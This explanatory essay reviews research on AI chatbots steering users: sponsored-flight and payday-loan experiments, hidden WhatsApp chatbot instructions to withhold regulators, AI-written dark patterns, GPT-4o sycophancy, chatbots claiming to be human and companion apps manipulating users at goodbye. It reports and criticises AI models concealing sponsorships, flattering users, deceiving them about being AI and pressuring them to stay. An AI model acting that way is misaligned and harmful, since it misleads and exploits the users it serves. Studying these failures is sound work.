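No model did well on everything. Claude 4.5 Opus never praised the sponsored flight above the one the customer wanted, but it also never mentioned that the airline was a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed sponsors hardest but also disclosed the sponsorship most often. A model's result on one of these behaviours is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on the others.

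The researchers found no false statements about price, flight time or stopovers in any model's replies. Older and weaker models were the main ones to hide the price. GPT-3.5, for example, did so about nine times in ten.

Some figures differ within the paper. In the introduction, Gemini 3 Pro recommends the expensive flight to 74% of well-off customers and 27% of poorer ones. In the results section, the average is 37% and the gap is 57 points, which matches the 65% and 8% in the appendix. In the text, Claude 4.5 Opus brings up a sponsored flight for 28% of poorer customers and 50% of well-off ones, lower than in the detailed results, which the table above uses. The broad pattern holds, but the exact percentages for these two models are somewhat uncertain.

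An average can also hide the effect of reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the expensive flight when it reasoned first, so its 28% average implies a rate of about 56% when it answered directly. Two products built on the same model could behave very differently if one operator switched off reasoning to save money.

Across all models, reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to well-off customers by about 17 percentage points. It lowered the rate for poorer customers by 9 points, but that change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap between the two groups, at 62 points, and only three weaker models recommended sponsored options more often to poorer customers. Perhaps longer reasoning is more likely to factor in a well-off customer's ability to afford the fare.

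### Does the size of the commission matter?

Wu and colleagues also tried to recover something like λ from the models' behaviour. They told each model the customer's wealth and the operator's commission rate, and fitted this equation to its choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter α is the model's baseline lean towards the sponsor, β is how much it responds to the cost to the customer, and γ is how much it responds to the operator's earnings. The researchers rescaled the two money terms so that β and γ can be compared.

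For most models β was clearly above zero and γ was small or erratic. Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, while GPT-5.1, when it reasoned first, had 0.81 and 0.35. *Just Ask for a Table*, the rerun of these experiments published in May 2026, gives a concrete picture for GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% moved the rate of sponsored recommendations by 5 points at most, and not always upwards. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 added about 80 points. (With $500, the customer couldn't have paid for the sponsored flight at all.)

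In the hotel site's formula, by contrast, a 20% margin has twenty times the effect of a 1% margin. For the language models, the word "sponsoring" seems to matter more than the size of the commission. An operator that wants to favour its partners only slightly therefore cannot rely on mentioning a small commission.

The models recommended the sponsored flight 21% of the time on average even when customers could afford only the cheaper, unsponsored one.

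Operators can ask models to behave better, but with mixed success. When the prompt kept the sponsorship request but added an instruction to act only in the customer's interests, many models favoured sponsors less. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly favoured them more, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time despite the instruction.

The payday loan result is the hardest to excuse as following instructions, because the prompt asked the model to promote the lenders only when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The users had problems such as overdue rent or a brother who needed insulin, and payday lenders charge very high rates for short loans. Every model shown in these results except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time.

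### The replication and the neutral table

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. All ten open-weight models favoured sponsors more when customers were well-off. These results are similar to the original ones, though the replication ran only 100 trials per model in each experiment.

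The replicators nearly got a very different answer. Their first version of the experiment, which they built from the original paper's description, contained three errors that produced no warning:

- The model that judged the replies ran out of space before giving a verdict, which cut the measured rate of sponsored recommendations to 4.7%.
- Some models put their answers in a field that the software did not read, so it stored empty replies.
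- The judge also read the models' private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there and concluded that they had told the customer. Measured concealment fell to 3%, compared with about 96% in the original paper.

All three errors made the models look better than they were. A company that tests its own assistant has little reason to look for such errors, because they give the result it hoped for.

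The results depend on the choice of judge even when the software works. On identical replies, one judge counted 47% as sponsored recommendations and another counted 71%. The gap was wider for disclosure, with one judge finding hidden sponsorship in 5% of replies and another in 33%. The disclosure row in the table above is therefore less reliable than the row on which flight the model recommended.

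The replicators then added short requests to the customer's message. The most effective was to list every flight in a neutral comparison table first and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten open models and from 53.0% to zero on the two OpenAI models. An instruction in GPT-4o's system prompt to serve only the customer was much less effective, lowering the rate from 45% to 26%.

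It isn't clear that the table caused the improvement, because the request also told the model to choose on price, and the sponsored flight was always the more expensive one. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without any table, brought the rate on the open models down to 2.4%. The experiment mostly shows that models follow a clear rule from the customer. Someone who cares about comfort as well as price can't give such a simple rule, and nobody has yet shown that a table alone would protect them.

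The replicators tested these requests only on the choice between two flights. Without such a request, the two OpenAI models named a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Someone who urgently needs rent money is also unlikely to ask for a comparison table.

### Retrieved pages and the WhatsApp instructions

Many chatbots search for documents before answering and add what they find to the model's input. The model then relies on text whose authors may have interests of their own. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) warns that posts by ordinary users can steer AI agents that search the web and write reports.

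An operator can use the same route. In October 2026, WIRED reported on hidden instructions for a Meta chatbot that answers support questions about WhatsApp. Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting social media posts, discovered them. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, by Redact's founder, Saltman (2026), describes how the company read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found 102 blocks of text that never appeared on screen. Most were harmless. Many referred users to other support channels or explained how refunds work, according to KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026).

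Two blocks were different. One concerned people who can't delete their account because they have lost their phone or number. The chatbot was to explain that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts automatically, after 120 days in most countries and 365 in the United States. The block continued: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The other applied when a user mentioned a lawyer or a lawsuit. The chatbot was not to refer to privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, even if the user brought them up, and was to suggest a qualified legal professional.

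WhatsApp told WIRED that the text was meant for its support chatbot, that a bug had exposed it, and that it doesn't want the chatbot to give legal advice. Avoiding legal advice is a reasonable explanation for the second block, because a chatbot that misstates the law could do real damage. It explains the first block less well, because telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp itself tells users in its privacy policy for Europe that they can complain to one.

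The hidden text is evidence of what the company asked the chatbot to do, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot did it or whether anyone gave up on a complaint as a result. Redact sells privacy tools, so it benefits from the story, but anyone can check the wording in copies on the Internet Archive. The text was there on 9 October and gone by 18 October.

If the chatbot followed the first instruction, a locked-out user would not learn about one of the main options. The company would receive fewer complaints, but no advertiser paid for this, so an auditor who looked only for sponsored products would miss the omission. The user learned of the instruction only because of a bug.

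### Adverts beside the answer

Paid placement has moved from experiments into products. In May 2025, Google put adverts on desktop computers into AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Just Ask for a Table* dates the start of advertising in ChatGPT to January 2026 and cites reports that the adverts were earning at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks.

OpenAI says that it keeps adverts separate from ChatGPT's answers and that they do not influence those answers. If so, this is a much better arrangement than the one in the flight experiments, where the answer itself contained the sales pitch. A labelled box under a reply lets users see which words someone paid for. An outsider could check part of the promise by asking ChatGPT the same questions with and without adverts, using the same model, and testing whether the answers favour the advertisers more when adverts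 are present.

Separating adverts from answers doesn't remove every incentive to steer. A company that sells adverts earns more when people talk to the chatbot for longer, and it may train or redesign the product to encourage that even if no advertiser influences an answer. The promise also covers only ChatGPT. A travel company that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model writes its own system prompt, and GPT-5.1 recommended the expensive flight half the time when such a prompt included an instruction to favour sponsors.

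## How choices are presented

The way a system presents options can change what people choose, even when the options stay the same. Shops and websites have long used a few techniques to do this. Each has a counterpart in conversation, where it is usually harder to spot.

### From the screen to the conversation

Suppose a shop sells washing machines through an ordinary website and through an AI assistant. The shop earns most when a customer buys its own-brand machine with an extended warranty.

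A default is what happens if the customer does nothing. On the website, the warranty box is already ticked, while the assistant writes "I've added the three-year cover to your basket", and the customer has to object if she doesn't want it. A single answer is an even stronger default. If she searches the website for a quiet machine, she gets a list of forty, but the assistant may name one and offer to order it. This also works through order and omission, because it puts one machine first and leaves out the other thirty-nine.

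Order matters because people look at the first options most. The website can put the own-brand machine at the top of the list, and the assistant can mention it first. With a voice assistant, the customer may choose before she hears the third option.

Framing means describing the same facts in a way that makes an option look better or worse. The website can present a running cost of $40 a year as "only 11 cents a day". The assistant frames every machine it mentions, perhaps as "whisper-quiet" or "a decent basic model". Framing can also favour all sellers at once. *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (Holtz, 2026) discusses a study by Quan and Shen of 905 hotels on TripAdvisor, in which AI summaries of guests' reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves. Holtz cautions that the study used one dataset and one summarising model, so other systems may not do this.

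Omissions are easier to notice in a comparison table than in a paragraph. If a table has no noise rating for one machine, the customer can see the empty cell. When a paragraph about the same machine leaves out the rating, a customer who doesn't already know that noise ratings exist has no reason to notice that it's missing.

Some websites use false urgency to hurry customers, such as by saying "Only 2 left" when the warehouse is full. Mathur and colleagues found companies that openly sold shops the tools for such messages. One of them, Boost, had a web page called "Fake it till you make it" about creating fake orders to make a product look popular. An AI assistant can tell a customer that such products "tend to go quickly at weekends", a claim too vague to disprove easily.

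The last technique is to make refusing harder than accepting. On the website, the customer can add the warranty with one click but needs three screens to remove it. The assistant adds it when she types "ok", but answers "no thanks" by asking why, and then by describing what a repair costs. She has to write a reply each time, which is more work than clicking, and may feel rude if she just stops. (Assistants can also make refusal harder through emotional appeals.)

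The evidence is probably best for defaults and effort. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) pools earlier experiments and estimates an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations for defaults and 0.67 for added inconvenience. ("Sludge" is friction that gets in people's way.) But the second estimate rests on only five results, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19.

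### What older experiments found

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested several techniques in combination. They gave about 2,000 American adults a survey on privacy and then offered them an identity-theft protection plan, which was free at first and later cost a monthly fee. The participants didn't know the plan was fictitious.

The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, "Accept and continue (recommended)" was already selected, and the only alternative was "Other options". People who chose that alternative had to click a statement saying they did not want to protect their data, then give a reason. In the aggressive version, they also had to wait through several screens about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded final question.

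In the control group, which saw a plain offer, 11.3% accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% of those who saw the mild version and 41.9% of those who saw the aggressive one. The mild design therefore had an influence of 14.5 percentage points, and the aggressive design 30.6. Tripling the monthly fee, from $2.99 to $8.99, made no detectable difference.

The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version more than doubled sign-ups without doing so. A company that wants its customers to come back may therefore do better with mild dark patterns. The mild version also worked better on people with less education.

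The first experiment can't show which techniques mattered because each version combined several. A second experiment varied them separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, but a message suggesting scarcity made no noticeable difference. This is some reason to doubt that false urgency works as well as its popularity with online shops suggests, at least for a product people weren't already looking for.

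Research on nudges is much more extensive but harder to interpret. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who gets a nudge does more of the desired behaviour than about 67% of people who don't get one. If nudges had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

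In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data and got a far smaller estimate. Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't, which inflates the average published result. Maier and colleagues combined two kinds of correction. One estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published. The other uses the fact that small, imprecise studies tend to report larger effects when publication is selective. Their method gives more weight to the models that predict the data best.

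| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, using each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as reframing a fact | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults and effort | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The critique's title slightly overstates its results. In the first corrected analysis, the data fit an overall effect and no overall effect about equally well. In the second, the data are about three times as likely if there is an effect than if there is none, which is weak evidence in favour of nudges. The evidence against an effect is much stronger for informational nudges. Whether structural nudges work remains an open question, since their corrected average effect could be zero or as high as 0.4 to 0.5.

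Szaszi, Higney and colleagues also questioned whether nudges have a dependable general effect in a separate reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022). Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions, because an average of a pension default and a reminder to take the stairs describes neither. Maier and colleagues' results partly support this objection. They found that effects vary a great deal in nearly every category, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero. Replication Index was still re-examining the 0.43 figure in September 2026, in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*

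Dark patterns can still be effective. Many nudges try to change habits such as diet or energy use, whereas a dark pattern often needs only one click. A company can also test dozens of designs on its customers, keep the few that increase sales, and profit from an effect that a health ministry would consider a failure. If half of all customers buy a product, an effect of 0.04 standard deviations adds about 16 buyers per thousand, which can bring a large shop a lot of money. But the critique is a good reason not to assume that moving a product up the page or rewording a label will have a large effect until someone has measured it.

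### Placement and wording in the e-book experiment

The e-book study by Salvi and colleagues separates the effect of order from the effect of wording. The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, one in January 2026 and one in February, meaning that they published their predictions and planned analyses beforehand. The experiments included 2,012 readers, about 400 in each of five groups.

On the search page, readers saw ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. Each request to a chatbot returned a row of five books, one of them sponsored. In the first chat version, the sponsored book came first and every book kept its catalogue description. The second looked the same, but the model wrote the descriptions and was instructed to push the sponsored book. The third added "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In the fourth, the model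 was instructed to persuade subtly enough that readers would not notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed a slant | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
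| Chat, persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Wording mattered far more than placement. This fits the sceptical view of nudges, although a row of five books is a weak test of whether order matters. Placement in the chat may still have had a small effect, since 26.8% is more than the 20% expected by chance.

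The comparison lacks a group in which the chatbot described every book with equal enthusiasm. In the placement version, the model wrote no descriptions, while in the persuasion version it both wrote them and slanted them. This probably matters little for the main result, because the sponsored books were chosen at random, so even-handed descriptions, however persuasive, would have favoured them no more than the others.

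Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) and suggest that this kind of persuasion is a general ability of leading models. But with only about 80 readers per model in each group, the experiment could have missed fairly large differences. The models may also still differ in how willing they are to steer people after a weaker instruction. In the flight-booking experiments, where the system prompt only suggested favouring sponsors, the models differed widely.

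### Labels and concealment

Many countries already require sellers to label advertising, so the version with labels is the most relevant to policy. Salvi and colleagues predicted that labels and a warning would reduce the chatbot's influence. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. After allowing for the number of comparisons in the study, the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Labels may help somewhat, but the share was still 33 points higher than with the search page, so most of the influence remained.

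The models gave sponsored books the same superlatives, and the alternatives the same caveats, whether or not the sponsorship was labeled. Occasionally, a model even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Readers can learn from a label that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the lukewarm description of the book beside it is part of the same promotion.

Only 39.9% of the readers who saw the labels said they had noticed any slant in the recommendations. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some readers may instead have made the connection and not minded, or thought the question was about something more underhand than a labelled advert. The results after the experiment slightly support the first explanation. When the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept their book fell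 by as much among readers who had seen labels as among those who had not, so the readers who had seen labels apparently learned something new.

The researchers also tested the labels together with the warning, so nobody knows what either would do alone. They compared readers from February with readers from January, and the two groups may have differed slightly.

Labels can affect choices in other settings. Holtz describes a long-running randomised trial by Choi and colleagues on an Asian car-sales platform, which labelled some summaries of customer reviews as AI-generated. The label increased interest at an early stage but reduced purchases later. Holtz warns that the trial compared many versions, which makes chance findings more likely. The label also disclosed who wrote the text rather than who paid for the recommendation.

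When the models had to hide their persuasion, 40.7% of readers chose a sponsored book, 20.5 percentage points fewer than with open persuasion but 18.3 points more than on the search page. The models hid it mostly by reducing the contrast between sponsored books and the alternatives. They gave sponsored books 29 extra words instead of 67. Alternatives received perfunctory descriptions only 8 points more often than sponsored books did, compared with 42 points under open persuasion.

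When persuasion was concealed, 14.6% of readers noticed a slant, which is not clearly different from the 10.7% and 11.7% in the two groups without persuasion. An operator worried about its reputation could therefore conceal its persuasion, giving up about half of the influence, with almost no extra risk that customers would notice.

The detection score in the table is the share of the books a reader named as favoured that were sponsored, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed nothing scored zero, and the average is low mainly because so few people noticed anything. Among readers in the open persuasion group who did notice a slant, the score was 80%. Readers could evidently recognise a sales pitch once they suspected one, so prompting that suspicion at the right moment may help more than teaching people about persuasion techniques. A warning from a separate monitoring program is one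 way to do this. A reader who is already suspicious can ask for a neutral table.

### Whether the readers lost anything

At the end, each reader could keep the chosen book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure would have taken the dollar.

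A one-dollar offer, however, is a crude test of how much people value a book. The researchers chose that amount because almost everyone in a pilot took the cash when offered $2. Most participants therefore valued books that cost $7.40 on average at less than a dollar or two, and few seem to have cared much which one they got. The data are also consistent with a keep rate from 5 points lower to 14 points higher with persuasion than on the search page. People who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more, but were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

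Choosing the sponsored books at random also made it unlikely that readers would lose out. A sponsored book was on average as good a match as the others in its row, and readers paid nothing for it. The random selection makes the experiment strong evidence of steering, since nothing about the books themselves can explain the difference in choices. But it also means the experiment provides little evidence about harm. A real seller, by contrast, might pay to promote a product because it is overpriced, as in the flight experiments, or might pay to reach only the customers the product suits.

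The setting also differed from ordinary shopping in ways that probably increased the effect. The researchers gave the models extreme instructions, telling them to "strongly nudge" readers and not to be afraid of being explicit. They also told the models that participants had consented to deception, which a real shop could not truthfully say and which may have made the models more likely to comply. Readers were asked not to look up the books elsewhere, while someone spending $800 on a washing machine would probably read a few reviews first. But a real assistant might have years of information about a customer and could use it to tailor its pitch. Salvi and colleagues tested one short session with one cheap kind of product, so the 61.2% figure is best read as what current models can do when an operator asks, not as a forecast for shopping in general.

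### Dark patterns in web pages that AI writes

AI also affects the older kind of dark pattern, because people increasingly ask language models to write the code for websites. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people with some knowledge of programming to build a page for an invented shoe shop with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Half of them made a product catalogue and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT twice, in their own words, to improve the page so that more customers would buy the shop's own shoe or sign up. The researchers discarded submissions that asked for particular design features or used words such as "force".

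Fourteen of the 20 first drafts contained no deceptive designs. After the two requests for better results, all 20 pages contained them, with an average of five each and a maximum of nine. The researchers counted 18 discounts that might be fake, 11 testimonials, 11 limited-time messages, seven low-stock warnings and several pre-ticked boxes. ChatGPT's responses explained the purpose of some of these, for example to "create a fear of missing out", but never included a warning that they might mislead customers. Only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about the social implications.

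Everyone had asked for more sales without asking for deception, but the model had evidently learned the usual ways to increase sales. Some of the counted cases are debatable because the shop did not exist, so any stock level or customer review on the page had to be invented, and a careful owner would replace it before publishing. But a countdown timer or a ticked box works exactly as written.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, ran a larger test without human participants. They had four models, all since superseded, write 1,080 parts of shopping sites, such as a search box, a basket or a form for cancelling a membership. When the prompt mentioned no one's interests, 52.5% of the parts contained at least one deceptive design. When the prompt listed business goals, such as maximising sales and reducing abandoned baskets, the figure rose to 68.3%. When it listed principles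 for usable design, the figure was 46.7%, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

The rate of deceptive designs depended heavily on what the models were building. All 72 banners for special offers had one, as did 82% of the cancellation forms, but only 6% of the search boxes did. Some cancellation forms offered to pause the membership but had no button to end it.

These percentages rest on a broad definition. The most common pattern, with 226 of about 1,060 instances, was the use of colour to encourage an action, such as a bright red button explained in the model's output as a way to create urgency. Another 114 instances involved missing information, often a sign-up form without a privacy notice, which a real website might well display elsewhere on the page. A shopper would probably mind either far less than a membership she can't cancel. Lin, in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*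 (2026), proposes scoring patterns by severity, with one point for a nagging pop-up and five for a free trial that becomes paid without warning. Lin plans to score 600 designs from several coding tools but has not yet reported results, so it is unclear how much the choice of tool matters.

Chen and colleagues also compare their results with the shopping sites in the 2019 crawl. Visual tricks and hidden information made up 63% of the deceptive designs in the AI-written parts but only 6% of those on the human-made sites, where social pressure and urgency dominated. The comparison can't support their inference that models rely more on visual steering than human designers do, because the software behind the crawl analyzed only text and would have missed visual tricks such as a bright red button.

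A second experiment tested whether changing the prompt could reduce deceptive designs, using two of the models and six kinds of component. With the plain prompt, 54.2% of the components had a deceptive design. The rate fell to 48.6% with an instruction to avoid deceptive patterns, 45.8% when definitions of the patterns were added, and 38.9% with a list of human values instead, such as privacy, informed consent and autonomy. The differences between the prompts could be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced 22 deceptive components out of 36 with the plain prompt and 11 with the list of values. DeepSeek-V3 produced 17 with each of these prompts.

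## Flattery, human-like cues and appeals to stay

People often like a chatbot that takes their side, talks like a friend and seems sorry when they leave. Critics call these behaviours dark patterns, though they don't resemble a pre-ticked box. Agreement mostly affects whether people act on advice, human-like talk affects what they confide, and an appeal to stay affects whether they continue the conversation. Any of these can also lead people to pay, since most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or adverts.

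### How approval becomes agreement

Preference training can make a model sycophantic because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. How strongly this happens depends on what else the developer rewards. OpenAI scores each practice answer on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

Suppose a user asks whether she should quit her job tomorrow. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

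Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

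OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The company later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test of this kind could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured success by users' approval, which had probably caused the sycophancy.

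OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would help with advice users come to regret, but not with advice that leaves them permanently and wrongly convinced they were right.

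### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models side with users and how this affects users' judgement. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on three collections of text. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models apparently did so 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

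According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This figure matches the average of the three results, so it is probably a gap in percentage points. The third result doesn't seem to involve a comparison with people. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers chose posts where readers had ruled against the writer. The models still sided with about half of these writers, which is hard to explain as tact.

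Three experiments with 2,405 American participants tested how sycophancy affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

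After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 25%. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points, or about 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where the sense of being right rose by 43% and 62%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. One likely reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

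Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore compare a chatbot that agrees with one that disapproves, and some of the difference may come from the disapproval. In the live chats, nobody could establish who had been at fault. The study also measured people's stated intentions just after one conversation, so it is unclear how many friendships suffered.

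People rated answers from the version that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted that version more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Some participants called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement. Labels also did little to protect the readers in the e-book experiment.

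Agreement is fine when the user is right, and so is encouragement for someone who has thought a decision through and wants support. Agreement becomes exploitative when the system offers it regardless of the facts because it keeps people coming back. A tester could give a model the same facts about a quarrel twice, once as each party, and see whether it sides with whoever is asking.

### Claims to be human

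In *The Ticker Tape*, an article for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, Phillips quotes the answers seven chatbots on five services gave in November 2026 when asked whether they were human. Five claimed that they were. A character on Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood", and one on Kindroid said it was born human and could bleed. A companion on Nomi said it definitely thought it was human. When Phillips followed up, it said it knew it was a Nomi but couldn't say whether it was truly an AI. Only Pi's chatbot said plainly that it was an AI. A second Nastia character called itself "not quite human".

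Two of the five were on Character.AI, and one was playing Oscar Wilde. Someone who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde presumably knows that he is dead, and the site has a small notice saying that the character is an AI. Seven chatbots are also too few to show how common such answers are.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, provide better evidence on how often AI systems admit to being AI, though they tested the underlying models and not companion apps. They asked six models in 20 different ways whether they were AI or human, under 35 system prompts, and repeated each combination ten times. With an ordinary prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", nearly all the models admitted to being AI almost every time. When the prompt only gave the model a name, sex and age, most of them did so less than half the time. An instruction never to admit being AI brought the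 rate below 1.5% for every model in text conversations.

The researchers counted evasive answers as failures, so the other half were not all outright lies. The models are also older, and each test was a single question. But the result for simple personas is worrying, because a companion app can hardly avoid giving its chatbot a name and a character. Telling the model to disclose when asked did not reliably fix this. When the prompt also told the model to hide that it was an AI, it disclosed less than 25% of the time.

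Gausen and colleagues propose a rule that would allow role-play. A chatbot could answer "yes" if a user asks whether it is her girlfriend or her maths tutor, but if she asks whether it is human, it would have to say that it is an AI. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction, placing a chatbot that corrects the user's impression at a lower level of deception than one that claims to have a self.

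The rule is a good minimum, but it only helps people who ask, and it works less well for professions than for romantic roles. A model can tutor someone in maths without being a teacher, but a user who believes her companion is a doctor may stop taking a medicine on its advice and never think to ask whether it is human. Even if she knows it is software, a companion that claims a licence it can't hold gives her a false reason to trust it.

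An AI system's claims to have feelings are harder to judge because there is no agreed way to check them. Such claims are expected in fiction, but when a user is deciding whether to renew a subscription, "I would miss you" works as a sales pitch, and the company has no evidence that it is true.

### Trust and confidences

The evidence that human-like design changes what users do is mixed. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions. How warm a model was and how well it seemed to understand the user's thoughts and feelings both predicted how much people trusted it and how close they felt to it, especially on personal topics such as relationships. Competence also predicted trust, but not how human the model seemed.

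The effect of human-like cues may depend on where people live. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that human-like features made people see an AI as more human, but that the effects on trust and engagement differed around the world. Results from American users may therefore not hold for users elsewhere.

There is less evidence on whether human-like cues lead people to confide more. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) argues from earlier research that people who feel they are talking to an understanding friend may share sensitive information without thinking about who else has an interest in it. The argument is plausible, and some experiments with older chatbots are consistent with it, but it doesn't establish how much more users tell a companion with a name and a face than a plain text box.

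People who confide in an AI companion, for example about an eating disorder, are also giving that information to a company, which may later be sold to an owner they did not choose to tell. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform, including the apps and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Phillips had warned that the bankruptcy could lead to the sale or licensing of users' sensitive data.

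Many people want a companion app to remember that they had a bad week and ask about it later. This becomes a problem when the app encourages users to confide in it by seeming as discreet as a friend, then uses what they said to sell something or passes it on. When a user starts to share something sensitive, the operator could reduce the risk by telling them who can read the conversation, though this would probably make some people share less.

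### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

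To see how apps use that moment, the researchers collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". The model exchanged four messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies.

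| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

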